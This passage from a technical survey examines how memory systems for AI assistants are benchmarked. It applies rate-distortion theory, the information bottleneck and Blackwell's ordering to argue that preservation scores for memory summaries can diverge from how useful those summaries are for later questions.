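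In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported problems with BEAM's released code while comparing memory systems with direct search of the original conversations. The judge's prompt requires a score of zero for any response that doesn't address the user's question. The BEAM paper's version of the prompt includes that question, but the released code left it out, so the judge had to assess relevance without it. Zhou and colleagues added the question back to the prompt.

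If a response states that the conversation doesn't contain the requested information, the judge should now count it as addressing the question, but give credit only if the criterion is about that absence. Without this clarification, a correct refusal on an abstention question could get zero for being off topic.

Their other change affects how event order is scored. The released code compared each line of a response with each reference event separately and accepted the first match, which could pair a line with the wrong event. The corrected version gives the judge all the lines and the shuffled events together and requests a one-to-one matching. The score is then the agreement in order multiplied by a measure of how many events matched.

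BEAM scores from before and after these corrections aren't directly comparable. On contradiction questions in the shortest conversations, no system in Tavakoli and colleagues' experiments scored above 5 percent, while the best in Zhou and colleagues' comparison scored 56 percent. The two studies used different answering models, so the judge may not account for the whole difference, but the gap is too large to treat the older scores as a reliable baseline.

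### Short histories and high scores

LoCoMo conversations fit easily into a modern context window, and LongMemEval-S histories do too in many models. Penfield Labs therefore calls LongMemEval-S more a test of the context window than of memory. Zep makes a similar complaint about LoCoMo, citing results from its competitor Mem0 in which a model that read the whole conversation scored about 73 percent and Mem0's best configuration scored about 68 percent.

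Fitting the history into the context window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. GPT-4o's accuracy on LongMemEval fell from 87 percent with only the evidence to 61 percent with the full history. Researchers can also force compression by limiting the memory's size, as in *WhenLoss*. Without such a limit, a system may score high by keeping nearly everything, and its score is then little help in deciding which facts a short summary should keep. BEAM's longest conversations avoid this problem for most models, but only ten of its hundred are that long.

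High scores also make it harder to tell good memories apart. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, the best results were 78 percent on LongMemEval-S and 56 percent on BEAM's shortest conversations, both from searching the original text. The answering model was a fairly small open one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so stronger models may well do better. Even with this model, the best system in a follow-up test correctly answered 63 of LongMemEval's 64 questions (98 percent) about a detail from a single user session, so improvements in preserving such details will hardly show up there.

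Differences of a few points may be chance. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 78 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.6 points either way. LongMemEval has only 30 abstention questions, so each one changes that category's score by more than 3 points. LoCoMo has more questions, but they come from 10 conversations, so a writer that handles one conversation badly will lose points on around 150 questions.

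## Rate-distortion theory: what a fixed memory budget forces out

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon began in 1948, gives the smallest loss that any memory writer can achieve in a memory of a given size. That minimum depends on what counts as a loss, so a preservation score and a test of later usefulness can favour different summaries.

### Size against loss

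The central quantity is the rate-distortion function:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(m\mid x)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,M)]\,\le\, D} I(X;M)$$

Here $X$ is the conversation and $M$ is the memory summary. The encoder, $p(m\mid x)$, is the probability that the writer produces summary $m$ after conversation $x$. The distortion, $d(x,m)$, measures the loss from having the summary in place of the conversation. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over conversations and summaries, and $D$ is the largest average distortion that the developer will accept. $I(X;M)$ is the mutual information between the conversation and the summary, in bits. $R(D)$ is therefore the least mutual information an encoder can have while keeping the average distortion at or below $D$.

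Suppose a conversation consists of many unrelated yes/no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the distortion $D$ is the share of facts the reader gets wrong. The rate-distortion function is then $1 - h(D)$ bits per fact, where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. Perfect recall takes 1 bit per fact. If the developer accepts 11 percent errors, half a bit per fact is enough. If the developer accepts 50 percent errors, the reader needs no memory because it can guess.

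The formula works with any distortion measure, so the developer has to choose one, and the choice may change which summary of a given size is best. If distortion is the share of the original text that a reader can't reconstruct, the best short summary keeps whatever is hardest to guess, such as a booking reference made of random letters. If it is the loss of weighted coverage, the best summary keeps the facts a judge considered important. If it is the share of later questions the reader gets wrong, the best summary keeps whatever those questions will be about.

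### Twenty-five facts and room for five

Suppose a session has 25 facts of equal length. A judge scores each for salience, and the scores add up to 100. Each of the user's later questions needs one fact, and the reader answers correctly if the summary contains it.

| Facts | Salience of each | Share of later questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 main facts | 12 | 6% |
| 5 details | 2 | 10% |
| 15 others | 2 | 1.3% (20% in total) |

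If the summary has room for five facts, keeping the main ones gives 60 percent weighted coverage and lets the reader answer 30 percent of the questions. Keeping the five details gives 10 percent coverage but lets the reader answer 50 percent. A measure of text reconstruction scores both summaries the same if the facts are equally hard to guess, since any five of them are a fifth of the text.

Whether coverage predicts accuracy depends on how the summaries differ. Replacing a detail with a main fact raises coverage by 10 points but lowers accuracy by 4 points. Replacing one of the fifteen other facts with a main fact raises coverage by the same amount and accuracy by almost 5 points. A developer could therefore find a strong positive correlation in one set of summaries and a strong negative one in another, even with the same conversation, questions and judge.

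The budget also matters. For each summary size, the next table compares the highest-coverage summary with the most useful one. When facts tie on salience, the writer picks among them at random.

| Room for | Highest coverage | Average accuracy at that coverage | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 facts | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 10 facts | 70% | 47.5% | 80% |
| 15 facts | 80% | 65% | 87% |
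| 20 facts | 90% | 82.5% | 93% |
| 25 facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With room for all 25 facts, the two measures agree, but the shortfall doesn't shrink steadily as room increases. It grows from 20 points with room for five facts to 32.5 points with room for ten. Once the main facts are in, any further fact adds the same amount to coverage, because the five details and the fifteen other facts all have a salience of 2. A ten-fact summary that includes the main facts therefore has a coverage of 70 percent whichever five it adds, but its accuracy is 80 percent with the five details and 37 percent with five of the others.

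These numbers are invented to make salience and demand diverge. If users mostly asked about the facts that had seemed most important, choosing by coverage would work well at every size. How far the two diverge in practice has to be measured, since it can't be derived from rate-distortion theory. But a result from a large budget doesn't carry over to a small one.

### A common objective for compressing memory

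Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply this theory to several kinds of memory at once. Their survey covers the internal cache that a model keeps while generating text, compressed prompts, models with a fixed-size internal state, and the written memories of AI agents. It treats all of them as attempts to solve one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\mathcal{U}(C_\theta(X),Q),\,Y\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{rate}(M)\le B$$

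The writer $C_\theta$, with adjustable settings $\theta$, turns the conversation $X$ into the memory $M$. The reader $\mathcal{U}$ answers the question $Q$ from that memory, and $\ell$ is the loss when its answer differs from the right answer $Y$. $B$ is the budget. The distortion is therefore the average loss on later answers, so this objective is later usefulness under a size limit. (The survey also writes the objective as an information bottleneck, which trades the bits kept about the past against the bits kept about the answer.)

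No writer can compute this loss at write time, so Colaco and Lahjouji describe the field's measures of importance as substitutes for it. Some methods for shortening prompts delete the words that a language model can predict most easily, which is close to the reconstruction measure above. For agent memory, the substitute is almost always a language model's judgement of what is salient. Weighted coverage is also a substitute, and the 25 facts illustrate how one can fail.

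The survey also derives a lower limit on errors:

$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y\mid Q)-B-1}{\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

$P_e$ is the probability of a wrong answer. $H(Y\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the right answer once the question is known, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. The bound holds because the reader's answer can't contain more information about the right answer than the memory does, which is at most $B$ bits. Fano's inequality then converts the missing information into a minimum error rate.

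How far a memory can be compressed therefore depends on the task. A question with two possible answers needs at most one bit from the memory, while an exact address or a list of prices needs many. A summary too short to keep any addresses can still be good for deciding what a conversation was about.

### The cost of not knowing the question

Colaco and Lahjouji also quantify the disadvantage of writing before the question is known. They claim that a writer without the question has an effective budget of roughly $B - H(Q)$ for each question, where $H(Q)$ is the query entropy, the uncertainty about which question will come. They describe $H(Q)$ as the exact loss from not knowing the query, but give no derivation.

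A simple case shows that the claim can't be right in general. Suppose a conversation contains 32 independent facts, each with 1,024 equally likely values (10 bits), and the user will later ask about one of them, chosen uniformly at random. If the question is known in advance, the memory needs only 10 bits for exact recall. Otherwise it has to store all 32 facts, which takes 320 bits. The difference is 310 bits, while the query entropy is $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits.

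A note recording which of the 32 questions came up takes five bits. The reader sees the question itself, so it doesn't need that note, but the writer doesn't have room for the other 31 facts.

Storing 32 facts in 15 bits leaves less than half a bit per fact. For facts like these, the rate-distortion function is $10 - h(D) - D\log_2 1023$ bits per fact, where $D$ is the chance of recalling a fact wrongly. At 15 bits, this limits accuracy to about 9 percent with any encoding. The claimed formula wrongly implies that 15 bits would be enough, since 15 minus 5 leaves the 10 bits that the answer needs.

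The formula is sometimes right. With two independent yes/no facts, exact recall takes 2 bits if the question is unknown and 1 bit if it is known, and the 1-bit difference equals the query entropy. In other cases the formula's result is too high. If the 32 questions were different wordings of a single question, the writer would need 10 bits whether or not it knew which wording was coming, but the query entropy would still be 5 bits. The extra memory needed when the question is unknown depends on how much the possible questions overlap in the information needed to answer them, which query entropy doesn't measure.

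The error bound is sound under four assumptions. $B$ must be a true limit in bits on what the memory can hold, so a limit in tokens has to be converted first. The reader must have no information about the conversation except the memory and the question. The set of possible answers must be finite, and every answer other than the right one must count as an error. The same two steps give the same bound whether or not the writer knows the question, although Colaco and Lahjouji say that the bound in its cleanest form assumes a writer that doesn't. The bound therefore can't be used to derive a penalty for not knowing the question.

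The bound is also weak when the question is unknown. In the 32-fact case it is $(9-B)/10$, which allows perfect accuracy from 9 bits upwards. But a memory of $B$ bits can hold, on average, at most $B/32$ bits about each of 32 independent facts. Replacing $B$ with $B/32$ gives a better bound. For 15 bits, the error rate must be at least 85 percent, fairly close to the true minimum of about 91 percent.

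*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that knowing the question helps a lot. It shows how to compute the lowest possible distortion at each prompt length, and compares existing compression methods with this limit on artificial prompts, questions and answers. The existing methods fell far short of the limit, and access to the question was critical. Tests on a small set of ordinary text gave the same results.

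### Rare questions

An average can hide the questions that a memory always fails. Colaco and Lahjouji point out that two methods with the same budget and the same average distortion can behave completely differently on the questions that matter. They add that reinforcement learning for memory writers usually improves the average but not performance on rare questions.

In the 25-fact example, the five-fact summary with the best average accuracy always fails on questions about the fifteen other facts. Suppose one of those facts is the user's shellfish allergy, which comes up in 1.3 percent of questions and so has the lowest priority when summaries are judged by average accuracy. If the developer counts a wrong answer about the allergy as 20 times as bad as any other, the allergy's weight rises from 1.3 to about 27, compared with 10 for each detail, and it should be the first fact chosen for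 the summary.

This is one reason to use salience weights. A judge's high weight for the allergy is a reasonable guess about harm, but it will look like a mistake on a benchmark that counts every question equally. A weak correlation between weighted coverage and average accuracy may therefore be partly due to the accuracy measure.

At the other extreme, *MemRefine* (2026) describes a method for compressing an existing memory to a storage limit, with the stated objective of doing as well as possible on the least favourable later question. According to the paper, a writer can therefore safely delete only entries that repeat others or contain nothing useful to any plausible question. This is a sensible rule for removing padding, but it doesn't help a writer choose between the facts that remain. With 25 distinct facts and room for five, every summary fails completely on some question, so all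 of them are equally bad by the worst-case standard. A writer that has to drop real facts needs to estimate which questions are likely and how much each one matters.

### Keeping the original

The budget is much less restrictive if the system can recover what the summary left out. Colaco and Lahjouji call this reversibility and consider it more important than any improvement in scoring. A system is reversible if it archives the original conversation and searches it when a question arrives, instead of overwriting it with a summary.

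In a test of the difference, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, read a long document in pieces and compacted its working memory at intervals. The document contained twelve scattered facts. One version replaced the memory with a new summary each time. The other archived every piece and retrieved the relevant one for each question. At the end, the archiving version recalled about 95 percent of the facts however often it had compacted. The summarizing version recalled between 33 and 56 percent, and did worst when it compacted most often.

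The paper describes this as a comparison at the same average budget, but that can be true only of the text the model reads. The archive still holds the whole document, so the reversible version has not compressed what it stores. For the 32 facts, it stores 320 bits and reads 10 of them after the question arrives. That is often a good design, since storage is more plentiful than space in a context window. But it avoids choosing what to drop, and it provides no evidence about which summary is best when the original is gone. The results also only weakly support the paper's prediction that errors accelerate with each rewrite, because the summarizing version had lost roughly half the facts at every frequency.

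In another experiment in the survey, the researchers used the same model, hid one value in texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, and tried six ways of shrinking the model's internal cache. With the full cache, the model always found the value. Below about a quarter of the full size, every method scored at or near zero, which the paper attributes to a budget smaller than the information the task requires. But a quarter of a 2,000-token cache is 500 tokens, far more than one short value takes up. The methods probably discarded the value because nothing marked it as important, which would be a failure of selection rather than a limit from information theory.

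### Measuring lost decisions

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proposes a distortion based on how much worse an agent's decisions become. For a question $q$ and a history $h$, let $\mu_q(h,a)$ be the expected reward, from 0 to 1, for taking action $a$, which may simply be giving a certain answer. The agent doesn't see the history, only one of $K$ possible memory states, and in state $m$ it takes the action $\pi_q(m)$. The distortion is the reward it loses as a result:

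$$d_q(h,m) = \max_a \mu_q(h,a) - \mu_q(h,\pi_q(m))$$

The loss in decision quality from compressing a memory can differ a great deal from the loss of descriptive detail. Suppose one user is allergic to shellfish, another hates the smell of fish, and the decision is whether to book a seafood restaurant. Their histories have little text in common, but the right decision is the same, so a single memory state ("avoid seafood") serves both without loss. By contrast, "we leave on 14 May" and "we leave on 21 May" are almost identical as text, but a memory that merges them will fail when the user asks for the date.

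Under the paper's main theorem, the exact forgetting boundary, a set of histories can share one memory state for a given question with a loss of at most $\epsilon$ if and only if a single action comes within $\epsilon$ of the best available reward for every history in the set. The proof is short because an agent with the same memory state and the same question must always take the same action.

Three histories may be unable to share a state without loss even if any two of them could, so checking pairs isn't enough. Suppose one user would accept restaurant A or B, another B or C, and a third A or C. Each pair has a restaurant in common, but no restaurant suits all three. The paper proves that deciding whether $K$ states can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

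The theorem applies to one fixed question, and the encoder in the paper sees that question before it chooses the memory state. In the 32-fact case, the encoder would group conversations by the value of the one fact the question asks about, which gives 1,024 groups, or 10 bits. A writer that doesn't know the question can merge two conversations only if, for every question that might come, one answer suits both. With 32 independent facts and exact answers, no two conversations that differ in any fact can be merged, so the summary again needs 320 bits. The theorem therefore applies much better to choosing from memory at answer time than to writing a summary months earlier.

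Its main results also concern the worst case. An appendix gives the average-case version, with an example of two histories that need different actions. If one of them occurs with small probability $\delta$, merging them can cause a worst-case loss of 1 but an average loss of at most $\delta$.

### Experiments with decision-based memory

To test the idea, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* introduces DeMem, a system with a fixed number of memory slots. It splits a slot only when there is evidence that two situations sharing it need conflicting answers. In an artificial environment, the researchers controlled how reliably situations with similar descriptions had similar best actions. DeMem lost less reward than the other methods with the same number of slots, and its advantage grew as descriptions became a less reliable guide to the best action. This confirms the mechanism, but in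 an environment designed to contain the problem that DeMem addresses.

A test on LoCoMo suggests that the problem also exists in more realistic conversations. For 1,000 pairs of questions, the researchers measured how similar the associated stretches of dialogue were. They then merged the evidence for both questions, cut it to a fixed length and checked whether a model could still answer both. Similarity hardly predicted success, with a rank correlation of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.55 for distinguishing compatible pairs from incompatible ones, where 0.5 is chance. This is evidence against using textual similarity to decide what to store together, but it doesn't test coverage, which compares a summary with its own source.

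With the same amount of text passed to the answering model, retrieval by similarity recovered 66 percent of the evidence and DeMem recovered 83 percent. A selector that knew the right evidence reached 89 percent, so the length limit excluded some evidence even with perfect selection. When the researchers replaced only the selection step in an ordinary retrieval system, accuracy rose from 64 to 73 percent. The stored text was unchanged, so a preservation score for the writer would not have detected this gain.

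On a subset of LoCoMo with annotated evidence, the paper estimates how much accuracy was lost at each stage. The limited number of slots reduced accuracy by 3.5 points, choosing the wrong slot by 4.7, and imperfect text within the right slot by 2.4. These estimates are rough (they add up to 10.6 points, while the observed loss was 8.6), but they suggest that compression was not the main source of error at this budget.

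DeMem's overall scores are harder to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 91 percent on LoCoMo and 85 percent on LongMemEval, about two points above the next best system, Mnemis, on each, but scores varied by around four points between runs. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks such as shopping and planning group trips, DeMem completed 24 percent of tasks on average, compared with 20 percent for conventional retrieval.

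Two features of the experiments limit what they can establish about writing summaries. The budget covers only the text given to the model at answer time, so a system could store much more. More seriously, DeMem decides when to split a slot by generating trial answers and scoring them against the benchmark's reference answers. On LoCoMo it did this during runs on the evaluation set, so the test answers may have influenced the memory. In real use, no reference answers exist when the conversation ends, so a developer measuring lost decisions would still have to invent likely questions or wait for later sessions.

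## The information bottleneck: keeping the past versus predicting later questions

A rate-distortion calculation requires someone to choose a measure of loss first. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that people rarely know the right measure, and that choosing one arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features matter. They propose instead choosing a second variable that the compressed record should help to predict. For a speech recording, this could be the transcript if the aim is to recognise words, or the speaker's identity if the aim is to recognise people.

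For a memory summary $M$ of a conversation $X$, the second variable $Y$ is a later question together with its answer. The method looks for the summary that minimises

$$I(X;M) - \beta\, I(M;Y)$$

Here $I(X;M)$ is the number of bits the summary keeps about the conversation, and $I(M;Y)$ is the number of bits it provides about the later question and answer. $\beta$ sets how much weight $I(M;Y)$ gets relative to $I(X;M)$. At $\beta = 0$, the best summary is blank for every conversation. As $\beta$ grows, the best summary becomes more detailed, but details that don't help predict $Y$ always make a summary worse.

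A measure of loss then follows from the mathematics. Tishby and colleagues prove that the best encoder satisfies

$$p(m\mid x) \propto p(m)\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid m)\,]\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much a forecast of $Y$ based on the summary differs from one based on the whole conversation. Two conversations that lead to the same forecast can share a summary without increasing this divergence, even if they have few words in common.

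Including the question in $Y$ has a side effect. If $Q$ is the question and $A$ the answer, then

$$I(M;Y) = I(M;Q) + I(M;A\mid Q).$$

The first term measures how much the summary helps predict the question. The reader sees the question anyway, so only the second term measures help with answering it. A summary that reads "the user talked about Lisbon" helps predict questions about Lisbon but answers very few of them. Colaco and Lahjouji use only the second term in their version of the objective. The two versions are equal when the question doesn't depend on the conversation, as in the examples below.

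### What preservation guarantees

A score that ignores later questions corresponds to the $I(X;M)$ term of the formula. Source coverage counts facts instead of bits, but it depends only on the conversation, the summary and perhaps a judge's view of what is important. Ranking summaries by coverage therefore rewards keeping more of the conversation, which the bottleneck penalises. If two summaries are equally good for later questions, the one that keeps less scores better under the formula.

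The two quantities are still related, through a result called the data-processing inequality. It needs one condition: the writer uses nothing except the conversation, so that the summary adds no information about $Y$ for someone who already has the conversation, or $I(M;Y\mid X) = 0$. The information that $X$ and $M$ together provide about $Y$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(M;Y\mid X) = I(M;Y) + I(X;Y\mid M).$$

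The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

$$I(M;Y) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y\mid M) \le I(X;Y).$$

The subtracted term, $I(X;Y\mid M)$, is what the conversation could still add for a reader who has the summary, and it is the loss that matters later. Petrov and colleagues apply the inequality to AI memory to argue that compression can't increase the information available about future answers. By the same reasoning, a system that revises a summary without going back to the conversation can't restore a lost detail, and neither can a better reader who has only the summary. The detail has to come from another source, such as the user or an archive of the conversation.

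The same argument in the other direction gives $I(M;Y) \le I(X;M)$, so a summary can't provide more bits about later questions than it keeps about the conversation. Very low preservation therefore guarantees low usefulness, but high preservation only raises this upper limit.

### Four bits against one

Suppose a user is planning a trip to one of 16 equally likely destinations, so recording the destination takes four bits. She also mentions whether she has bought travel insurance. She is equally likely to have bought it or not, whatever the destination. Memory A records only the destination, and memory B records only whether she is insured. Later she asks, "Did I buy travel insurance?"

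| | Memory A: destination | Memory B: insured or not |
|---|---|---|
| Bits kept about the conversation, $I(X;M)$ | 4 | 1 |
| Bits about the later answer, $I(M;Y)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers | 50% | 100% |

Memory A preserves four times as much information about $X$, but a reader using it can do no better than chance at predicting $Y$. A larger $I(X;M)$ therefore doesn't imply a larger $I(M;Y)$. The example is artificial, but real summaries can also lose a negation.

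If the user sometimes asks about the destination instead, memory B still gives more correct answers as long as fewer than about 35 percent of questions concern the destination. At 30 percent, A gets 65 percent right and B gets 72 percent (including a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the destination). But A provides 1.2 bits about the answer on average and B only 0.7, because the answer to a destination question carries four bits and the answer to an insurance question carries one. So even $I(M;Y)$, which takes later questions into account, can be higher for the memory that gives fewer correct answers.

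*Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a small experiment with language models. The experiment used 24 pairs of artificial event logs. Both logs in a pair give the same answer to the current question, but a later event makes the right answers differ. For example, the current value may be X in both logs, while the previous value was A in one and B in the other. If a later event revokes X, the right answer becomes A for the first log and B for the second. A memory that keeps only X is identical for both logs, so no reader can answer the later question correctly more than half the time on average.

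With a DeepSeek model as the reader, a memory that kept only the latest record for each item scored 96 out of 96 before the later event and 32 after it, while a memory that also kept older valid records scored 96 both times. With a GLM model, the latest-only memory led 84 to 78 before the event and trailed 23 to 82 after it. Testing only on current questions would have shown a tie with DeepSeek and, with GLM, favoured the memory that did far worse later. This was a single-author pilot, and the memory writer had advance information about which items the questions would cover, which made its task easier than summarising an ordinary conversation.

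### Better for every task

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) distinguishes several ways of comparing signals. One is to measure how much each signal helps with a fixed decision, as a memory benchmark does. Another is to measure how much content a signal has, whatever its use, and preservation scores are closest to this. A third is to ask whether one signal is more useful than another for every decision.

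The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal, such as a summary, is at least as good as another for every task. As Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, this happens exactly when someone could produce the second signal from the first alone, possibly with some added randomness, a process they call garbling. One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, because a reader with the first signal can produce the second and use it as they otherwise would have. It is much harder to prove the converse, that if one signal is at least as good for every task, the other can be produced from it.

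This is a strong condition. A summary is at least as good as the same summary with two sentences deleted. But nobody can work out from the destination whether the user is insured, or the reverse, so neither memory A nor memory B is better for every task. Two writers with the same word limit will usually produce summaries that each contain something missing from the other. (Strictly, the theorem compares methods of writing summaries over all possible conversations, not two individual texts.)

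A single number can't represent this relation because it ranks every pair of summaries. Whichever of A and B scores higher, the other is better for some later question. A preservation score is therefore more reliable for comparing a summary with a shortened version of itself than for comparing summaries by two writers who chose different facts.

If one summary is better than another for every task, as Blackwell's order requires, it also keeps at least as many bits of mutual information. But keeping more bits does not make a summary better for every task. Rauh and colleagues give an example with two signals about a situation that has three possible states, in one of which the agent gets no reward whatever it does. The first signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state and the second carries 0.31, yet the agent's average reward is 3/8 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Much of the extra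 information concerns the state in which the agent's choice makes no difference. They also note that a signal can carry at least as many bits as another for every possible distribution of states and still be worse for some decision.

Economists have looked for weaker orderings that can compare more signals. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) proposes one, along with a measure of how far a pair of signals is from satisfying Blackwell's condition. The measure is easy to compute when there are finitely many signals, but it requires the probability of each signal in each state, and nobody has those probabilities for free-text summaries of real conversations.

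Blackwell's theorem also assumes that readers make the best possible use of the text, which real readers don't. In the *LazyMem* test, adding all the surrounding messages to the evidence made answers much less accurate, whereas an ideal reader would have done at least as well with the longer input.

*MemCoRe* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bottleneck to memory by making the second variable the evidence needed for a question, $T$, and measuring $I(M,Q;T)$. It examines A-MEM, which keeps nearly all the original text, and finds that close to half of the needed evidence was missing from the 20 entries A-MEM retrieved. More than a quarter of those entries were near-duplicates. The paper describes such a memory as having high $I(X;M)$ but low $I(M,Q;T)$. That description can't be right if the evidence is still in the memory, because adding duplicates never reduces mutual information.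 The retriever failed to find information that was in the memory, and neither term measures that failure.

### Writing without knowing the later questions

Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is available, and leave estimating it to learning theory. For memory, this is the joint distribution of conversations and the questions people later ask about them. A developer may have some records of past users, but when the writer summarises a new conversation, nobody knows what this user will ask in three months. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) adds that deleting too much and storing too much are both hard to correct. Deleting an early constraint that looks irrelevant may do irreversible harm, while storing too much can clutter retrieval in ways that show only after many interactions.

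One response is to replace the calculation with a language model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues call mutual information over text intractable, so their system has a model decide whether each new observation repeats an existing entry, adds to it or is unrelated, and then merges, links or appends it. This handles duplicates sensibly, but judging overlap with the past doesn't predict later questions. *MemRefine* has a model make a similar judgement and justifies this by its worst-case objective.

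*FOCUS* (Dixit, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to estimating $I(M;Y)$. It shortens an AI agent's history partway through a task, so $Y$ is the rest of the task. It splits the history into steps, each containing the agent's reasoning, its action and the result, and values each step by how much removing it changes the forecast of the agent's future. On average, this value equals $I(s_i; Y\mid \text{rest})$, the information that step $s_i$ adds about the future beyond what all the other steps provide.

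Adding up these values isn't generally the same as measuring what the kept steps provide together. Dixit and colleagues therefore assume bounded interaction: with respect to the future, a kept step has little overlap with the rest of the history and little need to be combined with it. Under that assumption,

$$\Big|\, I(M;Y) - \sum_{i \in M} I(s_i;Y\mid \text{rest}) \,\Big| \le \bar\varepsilon,$$

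where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the total interaction allowed. Choosing the steps with the highest total value then comes close to solving the bottleneck problem.

When the assumption fails, the values can be too low or too high. If a user mentions a shellfish allergy in two sessions, removing either mention loses nothing because the other remains. Each mention therefore has a value of zero, and a writer that relies on these values may delete both. The values are too high when facts are useful only in combination. Suppose two people independently choose between two equally likely dates, and the later question is whether they chose the same one. Each date is worth one bit when the other is present and nothing on its own. The values add up to two bits, although the answer contains only one. A writer with room for one date would value it at one bit, even though that date alone wouldn't help answer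 the question.

Dixit and colleagues argue that the relative error shrinks in long tasks because the number of future events grows while each step interacts with only a few of them. They acknowledge that the condition fails when one future event depends on many steps at once. The argument is also less convincing for memory summaries, since even a long series of conversations may lead to only a few questions, some of which combine facts from several sessions.

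The system estimates the values by having a model sketch several plans for finishing the task and cite the earlier steps that each plan depends on. It keeps the steps cited often enough. A second check keeps steps such as failed login attempts, which no plan depends on but which the agent might repeat if it forgot them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that use simulated apps, GPT-4.1 completed 56 percent of tasks with its full history and 65 percent with this method. It completed 43.5 percent when a model was simply prompted to compress the history.

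These results are good evidence that forecasting needs can work when the agent knows its goal. A plan for an office task depends on a fairly predictable set of earlier results. A writer summarising a chat about Lisbon doesn't know whether the next session will concern hotels, insurance or a sister's birthday, so its invented plans would be much less reliable. The method also keeps the chosen steps word for word, so it doesn't show the effect of rephrasing them.

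Zhang's experiment shows that a selection rule can appear to predict later needs by chance. In some of the logs, a later event referred to a record that had looked irrelevant when the memory was written. The selection rule that kept older records preserved the needed information in all 8 of these cases, but in only 94 of 320 versions in which Zhang changed the records' arbitrary identifiers. The rule had been breaking ties by identifier, and the original identifiers happened to favour the right records. A corrected rule that ignored the identifiers succeeded in 2 of the 8 original cases.

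### When forgetting helps

Details that don't help with later questions can take up space or distract the reader. In *Why the Brain Consolidates*, Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for dropping them. They propose that consolidation, the brain's slow reorganisation of memories after an experience, works by "predictive forgetting", which removes details that don't predict future outcomes. For example, a memory of a restaurant visit would lose the lighting and background noise if they had nothing to do with the quality of the meal.

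Their argument rests on a bound from learning theory. The generalisation gap, $\Delta$, is the difference between how well a system does on the examples it learned from and on new ones. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\Delta \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;M\mid Y) + C}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ measures how much the encoder itself has absorbed from them. The term $I(X;M\mid Y)$ is the information kept about the input that the outcome doesn't account for. If the memory depends only on the input, this equals $I(X;M) - I(M;Y)$. In the insurance example, it is four bits for memory A and zero for memory B. More preservation with no gain in prediction therefore makes the bound worse.

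Fountas and colleagues tested the idea on five image-classification datasets. They froze the network that encoded the images and trained a second network to refine the stored codes without using the images again. Refinement improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test results. In another experiment, only high-capacity networks benefited, since small ones had no room to memorise noise. Refining the internal cache of the language model Llama-3-8B on maths word problems also nearly closed the gap between training and validation performance.

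They report that refining the image codes increased the predictive information in them. By the data-processing inequality, a step that uses only the stored code can't increase that information. Their measure is a lower bound based on Fano's inequality, so it can rise when a classifier makes fewer errors, even if the true amount of information stays the same or falls. Refinement probably made the information easier to use. Rewriting a memory summary could help in the same way, but a score based on $I(X;M)$ would not improve.

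The bound itself is harder to apply to memory summaries, because it concerns a system that learns from many stored examples and then handles new ones, whereas the reader of a memory summary is usually a fixed model looking up something about one person. It is more relevant when the assistant must generalise, for example by inferring from ten restaurant visits what sort of place the user would like next. The experiments on image codes also used the correct labels to train the refining network, so it could learn which details were predictive, but a memory writer has no such labels for questions that haven't been asked.

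Fountas and colleagues do not recommend discarding everything else either. They suggest that the hippocampus may keep exact details of episodes while the neocortex keeps the compressed version, and they predict that compressing information relevant to the task makes generalisation worse. For example, the price of a meal may not help predict which restaurant a user would enjoy, but it is needed if she later asks what she paid.

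## Comparisons across systems: do higher scores go with better answers?

In theory, one summary can preserve more information than another and still be less useful. The simplest way to measure how often this happens with real systems is to collect a preservation score and an answer score for several systems, and check whether the systems rank in the same order on both.

### Mutual information as a score

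The strongest claim that higher scores go with better answers comes from He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*. They studied systems in which a small model, the compressor, summarizes a long text and a second, usually larger model, the predictor, answers from the summary. The compressor and predictor are much like the writer and reader in a memory system. They conclude that the mutual information between a text and its summary strongly predicts performance, whatever the task. An earlier measure, COSMIC (2024), also used mutual information to evaluate summaries without reference to a task. If the 2025 finding held for memory summaries, a developer could score them at write time without a list of facts or any questions.

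Mutual information between long texts can't be calculated exactly, so He and colleagues estimate it by comparing each summary with many source texts. They take $N$ texts, have the compressor write $K$ summaries of each, and compute

$$\hat I(X;M) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\frac{p(m_{ij}\mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(m_{ij}\mid x_l)}$$

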